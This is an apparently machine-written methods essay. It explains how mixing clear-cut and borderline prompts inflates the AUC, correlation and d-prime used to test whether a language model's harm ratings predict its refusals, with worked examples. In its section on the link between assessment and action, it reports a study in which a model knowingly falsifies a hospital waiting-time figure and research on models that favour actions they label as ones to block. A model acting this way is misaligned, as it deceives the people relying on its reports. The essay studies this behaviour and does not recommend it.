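# How prompt-set composition inflates the apparent link between harm ratings and refusals

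## Testing harm ratings as predictors of refusals

Developers train large language models to refuse requests that look harmful. A model can also rate how harmful a request is when asked, and researchers have begun to check whether these ratings match its refusals. They collect a harm rating and an answer for each prompt in a set, then compute how well the ratings predict which prompts the model refuses. The score depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the model. If the set consists mostly of plainly harmless and plainly dangerous requests, the score can be excellent even when the ratings don't predict which of the requests in between the model refuses.

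Researchers were predicting refusals before they began asking models for ratings. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) trained a classifier to predict whether ChatGPT would refuse a question, using only the question's text. The classifier was 76% accurate on 985 hand-labelled questions.

### How the test works

The researcher presents each prompt to the model in two separate conversations. In the first, the researcher asks the model for a numerical harm rating of the request. In the second, the model responds to the request.

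Studies rate harm on different scales. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was an unmistakably criminal request. The raters used their own judgment for everything else. A researcher can give a model the same two examples.

Some designs also consider benefits, since a request can carry a little risk and still deserve an answer. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) describes a system in which a language model identifies who would be affected if an AI complied with a prompt, which actions could harm or help them, and what the effects would be. A second step weights these features and combines them into one harmfulness score. Unlike a plain rating, which the model gives directly, this score depends partly on the weights.

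In the second conversation, the model receives only the request, without the rating. If both were in the same conversation, the model would answer right after writing "9 out of 10", and it might refuse only to stay consistent with that text. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) uses this two-conversation design. The model first predicts whether it will refuse, states its confidence and rates the request's harm from 1 to 5, then receives the same request in a fresh context.

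Researchers then have to decide which answers count as refusals, which is not always clear. Reuter and Schulze set out to sort ChatGPT's responses into two categories but ended up with eight, because the responses lay on a continuum. Of the 1,706 responses they kept, 346 were outright rejections, and another 215 answered a related, more acceptable question instead of the one asked. Reuter and Schulze counted these redirections as refusals, and counting them as compliance would have removed a third of the refusals to be predicted.

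Refusals also vary by chance. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused on one run and answered on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on four fairly small open models, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the wording is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts did not get the same label ("refuse", "partial" or "comply") on every run. Some of that variation is noise in the labels, which a language model assigned. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the overall label from the full set of runs 92.5% of the time.

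Larsen found that a model responded less consistently to the prompts it complied with more often, so a single response is least reliable for the requests that are hardest to predict. To address this, researchers can sample several responses to each prompt and record the refusal rate, which is the share of those responses in which the model declines. If an analysis needs a yes-or-no outcome, they can count a prompt as refused when its rate exceeds 50%, though this treats rates of 55% and 100% alike.

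### Why a link would matter

If harm ratings predict refusals, that would suggest that the model's stated assessment of harm affects what it does. It would also make questioning a model an easy way to learn how it will behave, but neither conclusion should be assumed.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example of a model acting against its own assessment. In one scenario, a hospital administrator named Dana has to report the quarter's average waiting time. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. In a conversation that described Dana from outside, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct picked the honest entry as the right one. In a separate conversation that cast the model as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it took the option it had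 judged wrong about one time in five. Other models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, showed no such gap that the test could detect. Two models built on the same Llama 3.1 weights but with different later training also differed, with only one showing the gap. The link between assessment and action should therefore be measured separately for each model. The one-in-five figure doesn't transfer to refusals of users' requests, because Reblitz-Richardson didn't measure those and the scenarios offered a fixed menu of actions.

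*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites several psychological studies that found a similar gap in people, whose real moral decisions differed greatly from their answers about hypothetical ones. It argues from this that questionnaires are a weak guide to how an AI agent will act.

Even if harm ratings tracked refusals closely, the cause would remain unclear. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the models they studied have distinct internal signals for harmfulness and refusal, and that changing the refusal signal can trigger a refusal without reversing the model's assessment of harm. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested three open models in a simulated workspace and found that the models sometimes labelled an action as one to block but still scored it above the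 alternatives. Information about safety remained readable in the models' internal states while they were choosing. But when Chen and colleagues altered those states in the direction that pushes the verdict towards "block", the preference for the action shifted less than 4% as much as it did when they targeted the action itself.

A harm rating and a refusal can therefore agree without one causing the other. Both might depend on the wording of the prompt, which was the only input to the 2023 classifier.

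### Three ways to score the ratings

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a method predicts refusals. Reuter and Schulze's sample had about 400 sincere questions and 600 insincere ones, and ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones. A rule that always guessed "complied" would have been right about 69% of the time, so an accuracy of 76% is an improvement of only about 7 percentage points.

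The AUC avoids this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(refused > answered) + ½ P(refused = answered)

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the ROC curve, which plots the share of refused prompts rated above a cut-off against the share of answered prompts rated above it, for every possible cut-off on the rating scale. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to diagnostic statistics, credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the area under this curve is equivalent to a much older statistic based on ranks. This means anyone can calculate an AUC by counting pairs.

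In an example with six prompts, the model refused three, which it had given harm ratings of 8, 6 and 4, and answered three, which it had rated 5, 4 and 2. Pairing each refused prompt with each answered one gives nine pairs. A pair scores 1 if the refused prompt has the higher rating, ½ if the ratings are tied and 0 otherwise.

| | Answered, rated 5 | Answered, rated 4 | Answered, rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
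| Refused, rated 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refused, rated 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refused, rated 4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, so the AUC is 7.5 / 9 = 0.83. Ratings unrelated to refusals would give an AUC of about 0.5, and ratings that put every refused prompt above every answered one would give 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would be the same if the model had rated the first prompt 10 instead of 8.

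A correlation uses the distances between ratings as well. To correlate ratings with a yes/no outcome, one codes refused prompts as 1 and answered prompts as 0 and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which in this case reduces to

r = (mean rating of refused − mean rating of answered) / s × √(p(1 − p))

where s is the standard deviation of all the ratings and p is the share of prompts that the model refused. For the six prompts the means are 6 and 3.67, s is 1.86 and p is one half, so r = 0.63. Changing the 8 to a 10 lowers r slightly, to 0.61, even though the change moves a refused prompt further in the right direction, because the outlying rating widens the overall spread by more than it separates the two means. This sensitivity to spread is behind range restriction, the fall in a correlation when the cases cover only a narrow stretch of the scale.

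The third measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory and applies to yes/no predictions. The prediction can be the model's own forecast that it will refuse, or the researcher can make one from the harm rating by choosing a cut-off. The hit rate is the share of refused prompts for which the prediction was "refuse". The false-alarm rate is the share of answered prompts for which the prediction was also "refuse". Then

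d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose that a rating of 5 or more counts as a prediction of refusal. In the six-prompt example this catches two of the three refused prompts and wrongly flags one of the three answered ones, and d′ = 0.43 − (−0.43) = 0.86.

The subtraction separates the ability to tell two classes apart from a general tendency to favour one answer. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* gives an example from fingerprint matching, in which experts tended to err by calling two prints different, while novices tended to err by calling them the same. Such tendencies change the proportion of correct answers whatever the person's skill. Similarly, a predictor of refusals with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about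 2, and so does one that predicts refusal more readily, with 98% hits and 50% false alarms.

Because z is infinite at 0 and at 1, a predictor with no false alarms has no finite d′. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience paper, handles this with the log-linear correction, which adds a half to each count and one to each total. With small sets of prompts, the correction can strongly affect d′. On the six prompts, the corrected d′ is 0.64 with the cut-off at 5 and 1.47 with the cut-off at 6.

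### Clear cases and the borderline band

Clear cases are prompts that are either plainly harmless, such as the question about Seattle's weather, or plainly dangerous, such as a request for help emptying a stranger's bank account. The model almost always answers the harmless ones and refuses the dangerous ones.

The borderline band contains the prompts between the clear cases, such as asking how to pick the lock on one's own front door or requesting a long passage from a novel still in copyright. One of Larsen's copyright prompts, run twenty times on the same model, drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers.

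Each study must choose where the band begins and ends and state its rule for picking prompts. It could pick prompts with middling harm ratings, prompts that people disagree about, or prompts that the model sometimes refuses. These rules may pick different prompts. Li and colleagues found that their raters disagreed most over prompts of intermediate to high harm, not over those in the exact middle. They also complain that safety datasets over-sample unambiguous extremes and so obscure the ambiguous middle, where they expect systems to fail most often.

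When a prompt set mixes clear cases with borderline ones, a test of harm ratings can mislead in a way related to what medical researchers call spectrum bias. The pooled AUC covers the whole prompt set, while the within-band AUC covers only the borderline prompts. A high pooled AUC can come entirely from the clear cases, so it can look like strong evidence that the ratings predict refusals even if they order the borderline prompts no better than chance.

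## How easy comparisons raise the AUC

The AUC averages over pairs of one refused prompt and one answered prompt. When a prompt set is full of clear cases, most of these pairs match something like a request to empty a stranger's bank account with a question about the weather in Seattle, and almost any way of rating harm orders them correctly. Pairs of borderline prompts are much harder to order, but they can be so rare that getting them wrong barely lowers the AUC.

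### Splitting the AUC by stratum

To see how much each kind of pair contributes, a researcher can sort the prompts into strata, which are groups of similar harm level. For any two strata j and k, let

- p_j be the share of refused prompts that come from stratum j
- q_k be the share of answered prompts that come from stratum k
- AUC_jk be the AUC for refused prompts from j against answered prompts from k.

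Then, summing over every combination of strata,

pooled AUC = Σ_j Σ_k p_j × q_k × AUC_jk

The proof considers pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, each picked separately at random. The refused prompt comes from stratum j with probability p_j and the answered prompt from stratum k with probability q_k, so p_j × q_k is the share of all pairs that combine those two strata. AUC_jk is the average score of those pairs. Adding up these averages, each weighted by its share, gives the average score over all pairs. The formula holds exactly for any prompt set and any way of grouping it, because the proof doesn't depend on the model or the quality of its ratings.

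Kallus and Zhou (2019) proved the formula for demographic groups in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) derived it again for clusters of any kind in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. They called it the first formal decomposition, although Kallus and Zhou had already published it. Sudjianto and Liu also point out that the AUCs within each cluster don't average to the pooled AUC, because the pooled AUC includes comparisons between clusters.

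The AUC is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the ratio of refused to answered prompts. Duplicating every refused prompt leaves all the shares p_j in the formula unchanged. But adding only dangerous prompts to the refused ones changes the shares, and so can change the AUC.

### An example with 240 prompts

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 240 prompts, with these invented results:

| Stratum | Prompts | Harm ratings | Refused | Answered |
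|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 96 | 1 to 3, evenly | 0 | 96 |
| Borderline | 48 | 4 to 6, evenly | 24 | 24 |
| Dangerous | 96 | 7 to 9, evenly | 96 | 0 |

The model refused eight of the sixteen borderline prompts at each of the ratings 4, 5 and 6. The ratings therefore do not help predict refusals within this band, where the AUC is 0.5.

Pairing each of the 120 refused prompts with each of the 120 answered ones gives 14,400 pairs. The three strata allow nine combinations within a pair, but only four occur because the model refused no harmless prompts and answered no dangerous ones.

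| Refused prompt | Answered prompt | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUC | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Harmless | 9,216 | 64% | 1 | 0.64 |
| Dangerous | Borderline | 2,304 | 16% | 1 | 0.16 |
| Borderline | Harmless | 2,304 | 16% | 1 | 0.16 |
| Borderline | Borderline | 576 | 4% | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| All | All | 14,400 | 100% | | 0.98 |

The pooled AUC is 0.98, which most researchers would call excellent. Borderline prompts make up 20% of the set, but only 4% of the pairs (20% of 20%) compare two borderline prompts.

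A three-way rating would give the same pooled AUC as the nine-point scale. If the model could rate prompts only as "harmless", "borderline" or "dangerous", every pair within the band would tie and score ½, and the pooled AUC would still be 0.98. A person could probably sort the prompts into these three groups at a glance.

A pooled AUC does put some limit on how bad the ratings can be within the band. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in clinical machine learning, notes that a pooled AUC of exactly 1 is possible only if every AUC within and between groups is also 1. Below 1 the guarantee weakens quickly. If w is the share of pairs that fall within the band, the within-band AUC must be at least

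1 − (1 − pooled AUC) / w

If borderline pairs make up 4% of all comparisons (w = 0.04), a pooled AUC of 0.98 is compatible with an AUC as low as 0.5 on those pairs, which is chance level. With a pooled AUC of 0.96, the minimum is 0, so the ratings could order every borderline pair backwards.

### How the borderline share sets the score

Let b be the borderline share of both the refused and the answered prompts. A fraction b² of the pairs then falls within the band. If those pairs score ½ on average and all the others score 1, the formula shortens to

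pooled AUC = 1 − b²/2

| b | Borderline prompts out of 240 | Share of pairs within the band | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48 | 4% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 25% | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 192 | 64% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 240 | 100% | 0.5 |

In every row, the ratings are useless for predicting refusals within the borderline band. A researcher could raise the AUC from the bottom row's value to the top row's just by replacing borderline prompts with clear ones. Even when half the prompts are borderline, the AUC is a respectable 0.875.

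The shortcut assumes that the ratings separate the strata perfectly, with every dangerous prompt rated above every borderline one and every borderline prompt above every harmless one. This is automatic if the researcher uses the ratings to define the strata. If the strata come from another source, such as human judgments, the ratings will probably overlap. Suppose the AUC for pairs of one borderline and one clear prompt is 0.9 rather than 1. The pooled AUC for the 240 prompts then falls to 0.948, which is still high for ratings that don't predict which borderline prompts are refused.

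The other assumptions are easier to relax. If the within-band AUC is A instead of 0.5, the shortcut becomes 1 − b²(1 − A). If the borderline share differs between refused and answered prompts, b² becomes the product of the two shares. Adding easy prompts to only one of the two groups is therefore enough to raise the pooled AUC. For example, if every refused prompt were borderline and 80% of the answered ones were harmless, the pooled AUC with A = 0.5 would be 1 − (1 × 0.2)/2 = 0.9.

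### The same effect in other fields

Ecologists know this one-sided version from models that predict where a species lives. Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real (2008), in *AUC*, argue that researchers can raise the AUC by enlarging the map. A larger map adds places where the species obviously can't live, and even a bad model predicts those absences correctly. In their example, a species is present at 10 sites and absent from 90. A model predicts it at 20 sites, including all 10 where it lives. The model correctly rules out 89% of the sites where the species is absent, yet half of its predicted sites are wrong. If the map grew by 900 sites where the species can't live and the model predicted nothing there, the 89% would become 99%, but half of the predicted sites would still be wrong.

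Weather forecasting is a purer example, because the forecasts can be random by design. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, simulated a planet with two islands where forecasting is impossible, so the best a forecaster can do is draw at random from each island's usual temperatures. The event to predict was a temperature above zero, and each forecast was the share of 100 random draws above zero. As the researchers raised one island's average temperature and lowered the other's by the same amount, the score from the pooled ROC curve rose, even though the forecasts on each island were unrelated to the next day's weather.

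When the islands' averages lie two standard deviations above and below zero, almost all the warm days occur on one island and almost all the cold days on the other. About 95% of the pairs therefore compare a warm day on the warm island with a cold day on the cold island. The forecasts order nearly all of these pairs correctly, and the pooled AUC is about 0.98. A forecaster who knew only which island each day came from could get the same score.

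Some real ratings show a milder version. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives one reader's ratings of CT scans from 109 patients with neurological problems, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The AUC is 0.893. The reader was less sure about 38 of the scans, which got one of the three middle ratings. Among those scans, which supply only 12% of the pairs, the AUC calculated from the paper's table is 0.63. Some of this drop was inevitable, because selecting scans by the reader's own ratings removes the pairs that the reader thought easiest. But 0.893 is still a poor guide to how well the reader did on the uncertain scans.

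### Improvements within the band barely show

Better ordering of the borderline prompts also has little effect on the pooled AUC. Suppose a second model gives the same ratings to the clear cases but orders the borderline prompts well, with a within-band AUC of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Only 4% of the pairs are affected, so the pooled AUC rises by 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016, from 0.98 to 0.996. Both figures look excellent, so a reader could easily think the two models are about equally predictable.

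A small drop in AUC on pairs of one borderline and one clear prompt would cancel the gain. These pairs make up 32% of the total, so if their AUC fell from 1 to 0.95, the pooled AUC would fall by the same 0.016. A larger drop would make the second model look worse than the first.

The gain is also small compared with sampling error. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which measures how much the figure would vary between samples of the same size. With A for the AUC and n_r and n_a for the numbers of refused and answered prompts,

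SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_r − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_a − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_r × n_a)

Here Q₁ is the probability that two random refused prompts both have higher ratings than one random answered prompt, and Q₂ is the probability that one random refused prompt has a higher rating than two random answered ones. For researchers who know only the AUC, Hanley and McNeil suggest approximating Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A). With 120 prompts on each side, these formulas give a standard error of about 0.009 at an AUC of 0.98, so the gain of 0.016 is less than two standard errors.

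The approximations are cautious for this example. Counting Q₁ and Q₂ directly from the 240 ratings gives a standard error of about 0.006, so the gain is about two and a half standard errors. A careful researcher might detect it, but the difference between the models would be far easier to see in the borderline prompts alone, without the other 192. There the AUC rises by 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.08 for 24 prompts on each side.

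Hamill and Juras warn forecasters about the same problem. When the two climates differ enough, the pooled score is nearly perfect regardless of forecast quality, so it barely distinguishes a good forecasting model from a mediocre one.

### Accuracy and d′ rise too

Switching to another measure doesn't remove the inflation if that measure still pools the prompts. Suppose the researcher predicts a refusal whenever the harm rating is 5 or more. This rule is right about all 192 clear cases and 24 of the 48 borderline ones, so its accuracy is 216/240, or 90%. A cut-off of 4, 6 or 7 gives the same accuracy. If a fraction b of the prompts is borderline, the accuracy is 1 − b/2. This falls faster than the AUC as borderline prompts are added, but it is still 75% when half the set is borderline.

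A rule that uses only a prompt's stratum would be as accurate as the ratings. It would predict an answer for every harmless prompt and a refusal for every dangerous one, and guess at random for the rest. On average, it would be right 90% of the time. Comparing the ratings with a constant guess, which made the 76% in Reuter and Schulze's study less impressive, doesn't reveal this problem. The model refused exactly half of the prompts, so a constant guess is right 50% of the time and the ratings seem to add 40 percentage points.

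With the cut-off at 5, the hit rate is 112/120 (93%) and the false-alarm rate is 16/120 (13%), so d′ is about 2.6. Within the band, both rates are 16/24, so d′ is 0. Most of the answered prompts were about the weather, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate low, and the subtraction in d′ can't correct for that.

AUC and d′ are closely related. Kallus and Zhou's formula for the AUC when the scores in each class follow a normal curve reduces to AUC = Φ(d′/√2) if the two curves have the same spread. Here Φ is the inverse of z and turns a point on the normal curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 2.6 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, which is close to the actual 0.98 even though the ratings in the example aren't normally distributed. The ordinary correlation between ratings and refusals is also high, at 0.86, but it is zero within the band.

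Hamill and Juras found the same inflation in the equitable threat score, which forecasters use for yes/no predictions. The score includes a correction meant to give random forecasts a zero, but the correction uses the pooled frequency of the event, so random forecasts for the two islands scored above zero.

### Reporting the AUC by pairs of subgroups

Machine-learning researchers who study fairness have already developed ways to report the parts of an AUC separately. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, tested a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. For each identity group they computed three AUCs:

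- The subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments that both mention the group.
- The BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with non-toxic comments that do.
- The BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares non-toxic comments that don't mention the group with toxic comments that do.

One of their test sets contained 77,000 simple sentences built from templates with 50 identity terms. Among sentences containing the word "homosexual", an early version of the classifier separated toxic from non-toxic ones almost perfectly, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word usually scored as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it. A later version, built to reduce this bias, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. Each of the three AUCs uses only pairs that involve the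 chosen group, so results for the other 49 terms can't hide the errors. The measures have since been used in other tests, including *HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for detecting hate speech.

These measures apply directly to refusals if the borderline band replaces the identity group. The subgroup AUC becomes the within-band AUC. The BPSN AUC compares refused dangerous prompts with answered borderline ones, and the BNSP AUC compares refused borderline prompts with answered harmless ones. For the 240 prompts, the three values are 0.5, 1 and 1, so the ratings do no better than chance within the borderline band but are perfect in the other two comparisons.

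Kallus and Zhou added a formula that expresses the pooled AUC as a weighted sum of such figures. They call an AUC between two groups the xAUC (for "cross-AUC"). Their main example uses data on criminal defendants from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had accused the tool of racial bias, and its developer had defended it partly by citing similar AUCs for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own risk score on the data and also found similar within-group AUCs, 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. But the xAUCs were far apart. The score ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a Black defendant who committed a violent offence 81% of the time. With the races swapped, it ranked the pair correctly only 60% of the time.

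In that case the within-group figures looked fine, and the problem showed up in the comparisons between groups. With harm ratings and refusals, the comparisons between strata look excellent and can instead hide a failure within one of them. Reporting the full grid of AUCs, with the share of pairs behind each, guards against both problems. It also lets other researchers recalculate the pooled AUC for a different mix of prompts.

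Some medical studies remove the easy comparisons instead. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes a model that predicts future illnesses. Most diseases are more common in older people, so a model could score well just by ranking the old above the young. The study therefore calculates the AUC separately for each sex and within five-year age brackets, then averages over the brackets. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) reports both the pooled AUC and an average of the AUCs within clusters of similar diagnoses.

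All of these methods need someone to define the groups, and a broad group can still contain easy comparisons. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) proposes a version of the AUC without fixed groups. It weights the pairs around one chosen patient and equals the ordinary AUC when all the weights are equal. For refusals, a researcher could centre the weights on one borderline prompt, but would still have to decide which other prompts count as similar to it.

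## How widely spread harm levels affect correlations and regression weights

Clear cases raise correlations as well as AUCs. But a weak correlation within the borderline band doesn't prove that the ratings fail there, because every correlation depends on the spread of the cases. Even a predictor that works equally well at every harm level has a higher correlation over a wide range than over a narrow one. Anyone who criticises a pooled correlation has to show that this difference in range doesn't fully explain why it is higher than the borderline one.

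### Range restriction and range enhancement

Psychologists know the problem from selection tests. A medical school can compare test scores with later success only for the applicants it admitted, most of whom scored well. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants to a school that admitted the 20% with the highest combined test scores and school grades. The test's correlation with success was 0.57 among all applicants but 0.37 among those admitted. Range restriction caused most of that fall. Zimmermann and colleagues cite the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people who passed.

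A standard formula converts one correlation into the other. If r is the correlation in the narrow group, and u is the predictor's standard deviation in the wide group divided by its standard deviation in the narrow one, then

r_wide = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.3 and u = 3, this gives 0.9 / √1.72 = 0.69.

The formula assumes that the outcome follows the same straight line in both groups and that the scatter around the line is constant. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1 in the narrow group. The line then accounts for r² of the variance and the scatter for 1 − r². Multiplying the predictor's standard deviation by u raises the line's part to r²u² but leaves the scatter at 1 − r². The line's share of the new total variance is the squared correlation, and taking the square root gives the formula.

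| Correlation in the narrow group | u = 2 | u = 3 | u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The table shows range enhancement when read from left to right and range restriction when read from right to left. A correlation of zero stays at zero no matter how wide the range becomes.

Karl Pearson published corrections of this kind in 1903, but psychologists usually cite Thorndike's *Personnel selection* (1949), which grew out of his *Research Problems and Techniques*, a report on how the US Army Air Forces chose aircrew. Le and Schmidt (2006) describe this formula, known as Thorndike's Case II, as by far the most widely used correction. It applies only when selection depends on the predictor alone. The version that Zimmermann and colleagues print is missing the square on u, and would give 0.83 in the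 example above.

Some researchers deliberately widen the range of scores by testing only people with very high or very low ones. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, trace the practice to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. If scores follow a normal curve and a researcher keeps only the top and bottom quarters, u is about 1.36 and a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.62. A prompt set with only clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts is a more drastic version of this selection.

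For a fixed number of cases, this design makes a straight-line relation easier to detect, so a few dozen clear prompts are a reasonable way to check whether harm ratings are related to refusals at all. But Preacher and colleagues object to treating the resulting correlation as a measure of the relation's strength in the whole population, and they advise against comparing such correlations or combining them in a meta-analysis. Comparing two refusal studies with different mixes of prompts raises the same problem, because the higher correlation may come from the study with more extreme prompts.

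### Why a yes/no outcome breaks the assumptions

Refusals violate both assumptions, linearity and constant scatter. A refusal rate can't go below 0 or above 1, so a sloping straight line can't continue across the whole harm scale. The rate has to level off at both ends, usually in something like an S-shaped curve. A yes/no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time and about 0.01 when it refuses 99% of the time. Scatter is therefore greatest among borderline prompts and almost absent among clear cases.

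Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, simulated thousands of groups of 500 applicants with a yes/no outcome such as graduating. They deleted the outcomes of applicants with low scores, then tried to recover the correlation for the full group using either Thorndike's formula or multiple imputation, which fits a curve to the known outcomes and uses it to fill in the missing ones many times over. When the outcome was a natural yes/no and selection depended directly on the predictor, the mean squared error of Thorndike's formula was 2 to 10 times that of imputation.

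Pfaffel and colleagues also stress that a correlation with a yes/no outcome depends on the overall share of successes, and nobody knows what share of the rejected applicants would have succeeded. Similarly, a researcher who tested only clear cases doesn't know what share of borderline prompts the model refuses.

### Splitting the covariance by stratum

The covariance of ratings and refusals is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. Like the pooled AUC, it splits exactly into parts. For strata with shares w_k of the prompts, mean ratings x_k and refused shares y_k,

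total covariance = Σ_k w_k (x_k − x)(y_k − y) + Σ_k w_k cov_k

where x and y are the overall means and cov_k is the covariance inside stratum k. The first sum is the between-stratum part and the second is the within-stratum part. In the earlier example with 240 prompts, the mean rating is 5 and the model refuses half the prompts.

| Stratum | Share of prompts | Mean rating minus 5 | Refused share minus 0.5 | Between-stratum part | Within-stratum part |
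|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.4 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Borderline | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous | 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All | 1 | | | 1.2 | 0 |

The standard deviations are 2.80 for the ratings and 0.5 for the refusals, so the correlation is 1.2 / (2.80 × 0.5) = 0.86. All of it comes from differences between strata, because the covariance within each stratum is zero. In the two clear strata, it must be zero because the outcome never varies. The outcome does vary in the borderline band, but it doesn't covary with the ratings there.

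As with the AUC, a closer match between ratings and refusals within the borderline band would hardly have changed the overall correlation. The closest match that 24 refusals allow would be for the model to refuse every borderline prompt rated 6, half of those rated 5 and none of those rated 4. The correlation within the band would then rise from 0 to 0.82, but the overall correlation would rise only from 0.86 to 0.90.

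### Comparing slopes

A defender of the ratings can reply that borderline prompts have similar harm levels by definition, so we should expect a low correlation among them. On this view, the critic has repeated Burt's fallacy by judging the ratings only on the prompts that are hardest to tell apart. This reply is correct for many predictors, but a correlation alone can't show whether it is correct for a given model.

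The slope is more informative. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, notes that sampling the extremes doesn't bias the slope of a straight-line relation, even though it raises the correlation. (He says the same of the covariance, but that is the slope multiplied by the predictor's variance, so it grows with the range.) For refusals, the natural slope comes from logistic regression, which fits

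log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × rating

where p is the probability of refusal. The left side is the log-odds of refusal, and the slope b is the change in log-odds per rating point. A slope of 1 means that each extra point multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7.

Suppose two models give the 240 prompts the same ratings. Model A's log-odds of refusal rise by 1 per rating point across the whole scale, so it refuses 27% of prompts rated 4, 50% of those rated 5 and 73% of those rated 6. Model B, from the original example, refuses half the prompts at each of these ratings.

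| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all prompts | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Slope, all prompts | 1 | 1.45 |
| Correlation within the band | 0.38 | 0 |
| Slope within the band | 1 | 0 |

Model B has the higher overall correlation and the steeper overall slope, yet its ratings don't predict refusals among borderline prompts. Model A's correlation falls by half among these prompts, but its slope is the same as elsewhere, so the fall comes from the narrow range of harm levels. A narrow range doesn't explain why Model B's slope vanishes.

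Even with an unchanged slope, the ratings don't predict borderline refusals well. Model A's within-band AUC is only about 0.71, so someone using the ratings to predict which borderline requests it will refuse will still get many wrong, whatever the reason for the low correlation. The defender has shown only that ratings and refusals are related in the same way throughout the scale.

The slope within the band is also hard to measure. With 48 borderline prompts rated from 4 to 6, its standard error is between 0.35 and 0.4. An estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with both no slope and a slope of 1, so it would be inconclusive.

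Noise in the ratings can also flatten the slope. Preacher and colleagues calculated the reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people) of an invented 15-item questionnaire. It was 0.81 for everyone, 0.42 for the middle half and 0.88 for the two outer quarters combined. People in the middle differed less, so noise made up more of the variation in their scores.

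This matters for refusals if the researcher picks the band by some other measure, such as human judgments, and the model's ratings are noisy. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.5 and the underlying ratings have a variance of 7.5 over the whole set but 0.5 within the band. Noise reduces the overall slope by only about 6% but roughly halves the slope within the band. Averaging several ratings of each prompt reduces the problem. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) also lists both slopes and correlations as sensitive to curvature and uneven scatter.

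### Why a correction can't replace borderline data

A researcher might hope to skip the borderline prompts and calculate what the correlation among them would have been. Preacher and colleagues mention that researchers can also use the range-restriction formula to reduce a correlation that extreme cases have inflated, although they hadn't seen any recent study do so.

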